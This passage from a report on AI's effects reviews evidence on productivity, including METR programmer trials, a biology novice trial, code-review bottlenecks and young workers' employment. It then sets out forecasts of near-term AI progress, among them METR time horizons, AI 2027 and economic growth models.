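METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks.

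| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 of the same programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, but METR thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI.

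Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI would cut three of them to 12 minutes each without affecting the rest. AI would reduce the total from 20 hours to 14.6, a saving of 27%. If the programmer kept those three tasks out of the trial, it would show no saving.

METR therefore calls its second trial very weak evidence about the size of the effect. Asking people directly isn't a good substitute. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents typically said AI made them three times as fast and raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been.

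### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. All of them could search the web, and a randomly chosen half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Nobody told the participants how to do the tasks or which materials to use.

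| Outcome | With LLMs | Web only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell task, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant. The group with LLMs also got further overall, and more people in it completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

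The headline result is much less informative than planned because so few people finished. The researchers had expected completion rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them. With the lower actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result can't rule out a moderate benefit, but it does make a very large one unlikely for people like these using models from mid-2025.

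Those models had beaten experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. In the cell task, they gave novices instructions that worked, but novices who used the models more heavily did no better. In the DNA task, they often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and the novices had no way to tell. People with LLMs ordered their first materials sooner than people without them but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful source, which makes sense for skills that are easier to show than to describe.

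METR's programmers knew more about their projects than the AI did and lost time correcting it, while the novices knew too little to correct it. In both trials, the model's knowledge helped users less than a test of the model alone would suggest. Both trials used models from 2025. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they still can't give a beginner the manual skill that comes from practice.

### A company that tried to double its output

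In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for review, and it is merged when it becomes part of the software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the company's records of 802 developers. In April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the monthly rate in early 2025.

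It is much harder to say how much of that increase came from AI. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same. If one developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while those coworkers go from 20 to 22, the estimated effect is (30/20)/(22/20), or about 1.36. This assumes that without AI, the developer's output would have changed as the coworkers' did. The assumption fails if people who adopt AI enthusiastically also change how they work in other ways that month.

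| Comparison | Pull requests, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| All active developers, April 2026 against early 2025 | 2.09 |
| Same developer before and after AI, at April 2026 levels of use | 1.72 |
| The same, allowing for everything that affected the whole company each month | 1.46 |
| Average since adoption, compared only with people who had not yet adopted AI | 1.14 or 1.18 |

He and colleagues take 1.46 as their main estimate. The last row gives two results from stricter methods, neither of which is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods attribute the steep rise of early 2026 to the passage of time, when AI probably caused it. That is plausible, since the gains grew the longer people used the tools, but the data can't rule out other causes. AI very probably helped, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

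The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in parts of the code created since 2022. In older parts the increase was 12%, which could be chance. The difference fits METR's first trial, where the projects were also large and old. Axios' *AI boosts productivity for workers but could hurt them long-term, study finds* (2026) reports that at another technology company, with about 200 workers, researchers found that AI increased what employees produced rather than reducing their work.

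The main problem was in code review. The number of pull requests tripled but the number of reviewers rose by only half, so each reviewer had to handle about twice as many. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Software reviewed most of the new code. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, which is somewhat reassuring, but this measure would not capture code that works now and will be hard to maintain. Monthly spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

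The company paid for unlimited use of AI and was keen on it, so He and colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper limit than to an industry average. Other teams have put more effort into review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

### From code to released software

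Pull requests are an intermediate step, and customers use only finished releases. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, through each stage up to release. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when these tools were less common. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own.

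| Stage | Output with AI, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A 180% increase in commits led to only 30% more releases. This is partly because lines of code are a poor measure of work, since an AI may write 50 lines where a person would write ten. But Demirer and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the work people still have to do. They decide what to build, review the changes and prepare the release, and AI has sped up those tasks much less.

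They describe this with a standard formula from economics in which each stage combines the output of the stage before, X, with human effort, H. How well one can replace the other is called the elasticity of substitution, and they estimate it at 0.25, which is low. If X and H have equal weight, an assumption that keeps the example simple, the formula becomes

output = (½ X⁻³ + ½ H⁻³)^(−1/3)

When code (X) and human effort (H) both equal 1, output is also 1. If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%, multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%, and even an unlimited supply would raise output by no more than 26%. If code could fully replace human effort, ten times as much code would raise output by 450%.

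This account fits the company that tried to double its output, where review became the bottleneck. It also helps explain the speed of the Bun port, which started with a finished design and a test suite that could check most of the work. But the formula assumes that the later stages will continue to need people, and He and colleagues observed a company hand over a good part of one stage to software within months.

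Demirer and colleagues also checked whether people were using the extra software, looking at Apple's and Google's app stores, Google's store for browser extensions, and the software site SourceForge. New apps became more common from mid-2025, most sharply in Apple's store and the browser extension store. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps attracted hardly any users. Either the additional apps aren't very good or people need more time to find them, and the data are consistent with both. The study omits software that companies write for their own use, which may account for some of the benefit.

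### What people and firms use models for

AI has spread furthest in programming. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and applied it to 30 million commits. They estimate that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States.

The Anthropic Economic Index is one of the main sources on other kinds of work. It matches requests to Claude with a standard list of the tasks in each occupation, and separates requests where Claude does the task from those where it helps a person do it. The index covers only one company's products. It measures what people use Claude for, not how much they gain, because a request that saves a minute counts as much as one that saves a week.

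Researchers at MIT spent three years interviewing people and running workshops at more than fifty companies. One of the three common uses they describe in *Humans in the Loop* (2026) is synthesising what several experts might say about a subject, so that one person can take on a project alone. The synthesis claim predicts this kind of recombination, although it shares existing knowledge and need not create new knowledge.

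Estimates of AI use in business depend heavily on the question asked. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* reports that only 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau in September 2023 that they used AI. Later surveys of workers put use at close to 50%. Part of the difference is growth since 2023, but a survey of firms would probably give a lower figure even in the same year, because many employees use AI without any decision by their employer, and a count of firms gives small firms the same weight as large ones. The bureau changed its question in November 2025, so its later figures aren't directly comparable with earlier ones.

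Use of AI has grown faster than its measurable benefit. *Everybody's using AI. So why isn't productivity budging?* (Fisher, 2025) describes a survey in which the average saving was 2.8% of working time, or about 13 minutes in an eight-hour day. The economist Anders Humlum was surprised that AI had spread so fast without visibly changing workers' earnings or hours. Workers may well use the saved time for things that company accounts wouldn't record.

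### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the same firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in total each month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work an LLM might be able to do.

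Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and June 2026. In the most exposed group it grew by about 4%, so there is no sign of widespread job losses. For workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three:

1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19%

Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment of young workers in other jobs. The gap was 15% in July 2025. It has opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, with little change in how many left. Older workers have no comparable gap.

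The 19% figure measures the gap between young people's employment in exposed jobs and in other jobs, not the share of exposed jobs that disappeared. If 100 young people would have worked in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, but ten of the first group take other jobs instead, the numbers become 90 and 110. The gap is then 18%, even though nobody is out of work. Such shifts may account for part of the result, since total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2%. But employment in every older age group grew over the same period, so young workers did fare worse than older ones.

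The pattern across occupations is more suggestive than the size of the gap. Young workers lost ground in jobs where people mostly use Claude to do a task for them, but not where they mostly use it as a helper. The losses were in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, such as that in textbooks and written procedures. Experienced workers did better in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice. We would expect this if LLMs are useful because they have compressed what people have written down. It also agrees with the two trials, in which the models lacked unwritten knowledge.

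Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they allow for how much education each occupation requires, though those requirements might be part of how AI has its effect. Exposed and less exposed jobs had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys.

### The remote-work explanation

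Working from home became common shortly before ChatGPT did, and in many of the same occupations. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they considered AI alone, they found that the occupations most exposed to it had cut back on junior hiring. When they estimated the effects of AI and remote work together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply, often to almost nothing.

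The Irish Times' *What if remote working, not AI, is to blame for weak junior hiring* (2026) explains how remote work could reduce junior hiring. Beginners need more supervision than experienced staff and learn a lot by watching colleagues. Both are harder from home, so beginners become less attractive to hire. The timing also fits, because junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT existed, as Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026) reports similar evidence from pay. The economist Joshua Mask found that new workers earned less in occupations suited to remote work, but found no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

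AI can't have caused a decline that began before companies were using it, but it could have caused some of the later decline. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, while the gap in the ADP data has kept widening into 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report that allowing for remote work does not remove the gap, and that remote work gives no obvious reason for the gap to be concentrated in jobs where people use AI for automation. The two causes are hard to separate statistically when they affect the same occupations, because a regression tends to attribute the effect to whichever one researchers have measured more accurately. The causes may also work together. Forked Lightning suggests that remote work split junior jobs into routine digital tasks, which made them easier to automate.

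Young graduates face other difficulties too. EPI's *Class of 2026* (2026) attributes much of their trouble to a low rate of hiring across the economy. Employ America notes that graduates' advantage in employment has been eroding since the 2010s. In June 2026, 5.7% of recent American graduates were unemployed, compared with 4.1% of all workers, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026). In a survey it cites, 47% of graduates said AI had already affected hiring in their field, though applicants seldom learn why an employer rejected them.

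Even if AI caused the whole decline in employment among young workers in exposed jobs, the effect on the economy so far would be small. NACE's *The Impact of AI on the Early Career Labor Market* quotes a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas calculation that the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points since November 2022 if every young worker missing from the most exposed jobs had become unemployed.

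The next few years should help to distinguish between the explanations. If remote work stays at about its present level while the use of AI grows, remote work alone is unlikely to widen the gap further. Brynjolfsson and colleagues plan to update their main figures every month.

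## Forecasts of near-term impact

The data on use, output and jobs stop in 2026, so the claim that language models will transform society soon depends on forecasts. Some forecasters extend a measured trend, some model how AI progress feeds into research or the economy, and others collect expert opinion. Their dates range from 2027 to the next century, partly because they are forecasting different events.

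### How METR measures a time horizon

The trend that forecasters extend most often is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and security to attempt a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

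P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and k is 1, the agent has a 50% chance on a 16-hour task, an 80% chance on a 4-hour task and a 20% chance on a 64-hour task.

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work unattended, and agents usually finish much faster. The human times come from people new to the task, and someone who already knew the project would often need less time.

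| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The first four rows come from a January update by METR (2026), published before it corrected an error that had affected its measurements. In that update, the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The choice of tasks affects these rates. With METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

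### From 16 hours to a working month

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If a model had a horizon of 16 hours that spring, reaching a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) would take log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings.

| Doubling time | Time to reach 167 hours | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 10 months | Early 2027 |
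| 4 months (a commonly quoted recent rate) | 13.5 months | Mid-2027 |
| 196.5 days (trend since 2019) | 22 months | Early 2028 |

The starting value matters as much as the rate. METR can measure a model's time horizon accurately only if the model fails a good number of tasks, and the latest models fail few. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, cites an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. If the horizon doubles every 4 months, it takes 20 months to reach a working month from 5 hours, but only 5 months from 66 hours. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the other 26.

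Trend extrapolation has a mixed record. If the original trend of doubling every seven months had continued from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the longest time horizon a year later would have been about 3.3 hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and even the lower bound of its confidence interval was 5 hours, so the trend underestimated progress. But forecasters who expected a sudden jump were also wrong. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen fairly good arguments that the horizon might reach 8 hours by August 2025. The actual horizon was less than half that, and he concluded that progress that year had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate.

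### Tidy tasks and real work

Unlike most office work, METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions, and come with a program that scores the result. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample, and concludes that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, because a model that can do a 10-hour programming task is clearly more useful than one that can do a 10-minute task. His objection is stronger against treating the number of hours as a measure of work in general.

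METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

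AI companies have begun to publish results from their own work. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models.

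The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used such figures to estimate 80% time horizons on real work. His estimates were about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after a generous adjustment for badly specified tasks, and 9 minutes for Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

A fixed gap would only delay the forecasts, by about 20 months if the gap is a factor of 33 (five doublings at four months each). Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. But OpenAI's figures show faster progress at lower reliability. Agents in October succeeded on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, while agents in March succeeded on 23% of tasks half as long, so the task length for a given low success rate more than doubled in seven months. Researchers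 may also give agents harder work as they improve, which would hide some of the progress. Naam's evidence is a good reason not to equate benchmark hours with office hours, but a few months of data from one company can't establish a long-run rate.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where she works. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although two of the six lead its general index of AI capabilities.

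### The AI Futures Project and its scenario

A scenario forecast describes a sequence of events. The best known is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the story, AI automates programming, then AI research, and soon becomes far more capable than people. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), co-author Eli Lifland says he and his co-authors wanted it to be as plausible as a story that detailed could be. Detail makes a forecast easier to check but less likely to be right. If ten independent steps each have an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%.

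The group's main milestone is the Automated Coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In that update, Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

By August the AI Futures Project no longer relied only on time horizons, since nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need. Its preferred method uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The simple version assumes that the part of uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate:

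months to the milestone = T × log₂((U_target − 1)/(U_now − 1))

Here U_now is the current uplift, U_target is the uplift at the milestone and T is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's estimates were 2, 20 and 5, respectively. The table shows how much the answer depends on U_now and T when U_target stays at 20.

| Current uplift | Doubling time | Time from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 21 months |
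| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 months |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 33 months |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 44 months |

The values of 1.04 and 1.2 match the results of METR's second trial with programmers, though METR thought those results were too low. Kokotajlo's estimates also draw on surveys in which Anthropic's employees reported that uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in about seven months. METR's first trial showed that people judge their own uplift poorly. The AI Futures Project replies, correctly, that a constant bias would not hide a rising trend, but the bias could easily have grown if employees became more enthusiastic as the tools improved.

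The group ran two other versions of its model, one based on time horizons and one on AI companies' revenue, and all three gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as some reason for confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it might be because the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

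They also graded *AI 2027* and estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. Their worst numerical error was in predicting AI's prominence in public opinion surveys, and a predicted consolidation of China's AI projects had apparently not happened. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The forecasts assume that progress goes as fast as technically possible, so a pause or new regulation would delay the real date without showing that the model was wrong.

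Even within the group, opinions differ. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought his version of the model was too confident. He lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

By November Kokotajlo had changed his forecast again. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as expecting the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, in 2027 after all. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, calls superintelligence in 2027 a realistic possibility. He disagrees with the AI Futures Project's odds, however, and puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research that year at somewhat below 50%.

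### How much AI speeds up AI research

These revisions followed an 11-week METR investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated in its 5 November report that scores on Anthropic's own index of AI capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers, but considered that share very uncertain.

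The report surprised some well-informed people. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But outsiders cannot check the result properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

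The acceleration may have other causes. Naam notes that Anthropic was catching up with its competitors for part of this period, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs. Higher spending is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, since a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) was a small randomised experiment in which participants spent up to eight hours making a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with one well-defined task, so it doesn't show how much faster a whole company would be.

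An intelligence explosion requires each improvement in AI, not just one, to shorten the time to the next, even though further improvements are harder to find. In a hypothetical example, the first doubling of AI capability takes 12 months and each later doubling needs 50% more research than the one before. If every doubling makes research twice as fast, the second takes 12 × 1.5/2 = 9 months and the third takes less than 7. If every doubling makes research only 1.3 times as fast, the second takes almost 14 months and the third about 16, so progress slows even though AI is speeding up research.

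The forecast therefore depends less on the size of a current speed-up than on how quickly new ideas become harder to find and whether something else, such as the supply of chips, limits research. METR found no sign of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

More AI activity also does not necessarily mean more research. OpenAI reported in September that its agents were doing 3.1 workdays for each human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that nobody has shown this produces 3.1 times as many findings. OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments, but they also had much more computing power.

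### What economic models assume

Economists usually forecast output or productivity, and their results differ by far more than the forecasts about coding. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) is at the low end. He multiplied the share of work that AI would affect by the average saving:

productivity gain ≈ 0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

The total over ten years is about 0.66%. He got the 4.6% by taking an estimate that about 20% of work was exposed to AI and assuming that automating 23% of that would be profitable within the decade. The 14.4% is the average saving in labour costs from early experiments, about 27%, multiplied by labour's share of total costs, a little over half.

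The same formula gives much larger results with other inputs. Anthropic estimated an average time saving of 80% in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). That would cut total costs by about 43% if labour costs fell by the same percentage.

| Share of work affected | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu) | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| 20%, all the exposed work | 14.4% | 2.9% |
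| 20% | 43% | 8.6% |
| 100% | 14.4% | 14.4% |

In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's approach with inputs they considered more realistic. Their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, about ten times his. Anthropic calculated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth, assuming that the whole economy adopted the models of 2025 within ten years. It did not count the time people spend checking and correcting answers after a conversation ends.

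Even the last row of the table, in which AI affects all work, amounts to only about 1.4% a year. Larger forecasts need a different assumption about what AI is. Acemoglu's formula treats it as a way to do existing work more cheaply, and is designed for fairly small changes. Epoch AI's GATE model, which Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues introduced in *GATE* (2025), treats it as a growing workforce:

1. Companies invest in chips and better algorithms.
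2. More effective computing power lets AI take over more tasks.
3. AI workers raise output.
4. Companies invest part of the extra output in more chips and research, and the cycle repeats.

A normal economy cannot grow for long just by adding machines, because extra machines are of little use without people to work with them, and investment cannot produce more people. If AI can do nearly every task, that limit disappears, and growth can become many times faster than any in recent history. Users of the GATE model can change how much computing power full automation requires and how hard it is to increase investment quickly, and both strongly affect the timing. But the fast growth depends mainly on the assumption that enough computing power will eventually automate nearly all work.

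Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios, described earlier, have a similar spread within one framework. The field trials found large gains in writing code but small ones in finished software, so evidence on whether AI is taking over the steps people still do would be the most useful for choosing between these models.

### What surveys and platforms ask

Surveys cover more opinions than a model but give less insight into the reasoning behind them. Their results also depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. The two events are nearly the same, since an occupation consists of tasks, yet the answers are 69 years apart.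 The date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in the group's 2022 survey.

The Forecasting Research Institute collects forecasts from a panel of experts and a separate group of superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts of when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the experts' median forecast was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The experts gave an 80% chance that it happens before 2100. Someone who gave both of the experts' answers would put the chance by 2050 at 40%, so their unconditional median would be later.

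In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a platform where anyone can make and revise predictions, expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The first question requires one system to do well on a Turing test and on tests of language understanding and school mathematics, and to learn an old video game. The requirements for the second include passing a harder Turing test and assembling a complicated model car with robotic equipment. An AI that could not assemble the car would not qualify as the second, even if it transformed office work.

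Recent experience suggests that experts have underestimated how well AI models do on tests and overestimated their practical benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute found, based on recent benchmarks, that its median expert was probably underestimating progress substantially. But experts had expected AI to save time for the programmers in METR's study, and it slowed them down. A forecaster could correctly predict what next year's models can do and still badly misjudge how much they help.

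### Reasons to expect slower change

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio, doubts that LLMs can reach human-level intelligence and calls them "not a viable path" in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). He has long argued that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as the text used to train a large model.

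Counting bytes probably overstates how much the child has learned, since Finzi and colleagues found that most of the information in images is unpredictable detail. LeCun's argument most weakens forecasts that include physical work. It matters less for forecasts of an Automated Coder, which would work entirely with text and could have a large effect without matching human abilities in general.

LeCun has also argued that errors multiply when a model generates one token after another. If each step has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake, a sequence of 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time. This calculation assumes that the model cannot notice and repair its mistakes. Agents that run tests often can, and the rise in time horizons suggests that they have become better at doing so.

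The philosopher Toby Ord accepts that progress has been fast but expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", as he wrote in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion. Part of his case concerns the compute used for reinforcement learning. If it makes up 1% of a model's training compute, developers can increase it tenfold and raise the total by only 9%. Once it makes up half, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. If recent gains came largely from expanding reinforcement learning while its share was small, further gains will soon require much more compute. METR's finding of faster progress up to October 2026 doesn't contradict him, because his prediction is about the following years. Better algorithms or AI-assisted research could offset the growing need for compute.

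Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's effects on the economy will take decades even if its abilities improve quickly. Developers first have to turn new methods into useful products, then people have to learn to use them and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign buildings and workflows arranged around a central steam engine. Regulation slows adoption further in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous.

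The bottleneck in code review and the low use of new apps both fit this account. It applies least well to AI companies, which write their own software, need few outside approvals and adopt new models before anyone else. Research at those companies could therefore accelerate greatly while hospitals and government offices change slowly. The AI Futures Project would then be right about the Automated Coder, and Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about the economy for some years, unless much more capable AI also removed the obstacles to adoption.

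### Sharing knowledge or working alone

Some of these forecasts assume that AI gives people wider access to knowledge and helps them with their existing work, while others assume that it does the work without them.

| Forecast | Event or quantity | Value | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% in total | Help with existing work, and some automation |
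| Aghion and Bunel | Extra productivity growth | 0.68 points a year | The same |
| Anthropic's estimate | Extra labour productivity growth | 1.8 points a year | Wide access to the models of 2025 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Large economic effects | Decades | People stay in control of the work |
| Korinek and colleagues | Extra US output in 2030 | 1.6% to 32% | From limited help to widespread autonomy |
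| METR's trend, extended | Even odds on a tidy month-long software task | Early 2027 to early 2028 | Autonomous work |
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo, April 2026) | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Autonomous work |
| GATE | Economic growth | Far above historical rates | Autonomous work in nearly every task |
| AI Impacts (2023) | Every task, without help | 2047 | Autonomous work |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Better than top professionals at non-physical jobs | 2050, if before 2100 | Autonomous work |
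| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 | Autonomous work, including some with robots |

A model that has compressed much of what people have written can make that knowledge cheaper and easier to use. The synthesis claim directly supports only forecasts based on this effect, which range from a barely noticeable change to a considerable one. None of them predicts a change close to the scale of the industrial revolution within a few years. Forecasts that do, such as GATE's, require agents that can complete long projects without help. That ability depends heavily on post-training and on tools for checking results, as well as on stored knowledge.

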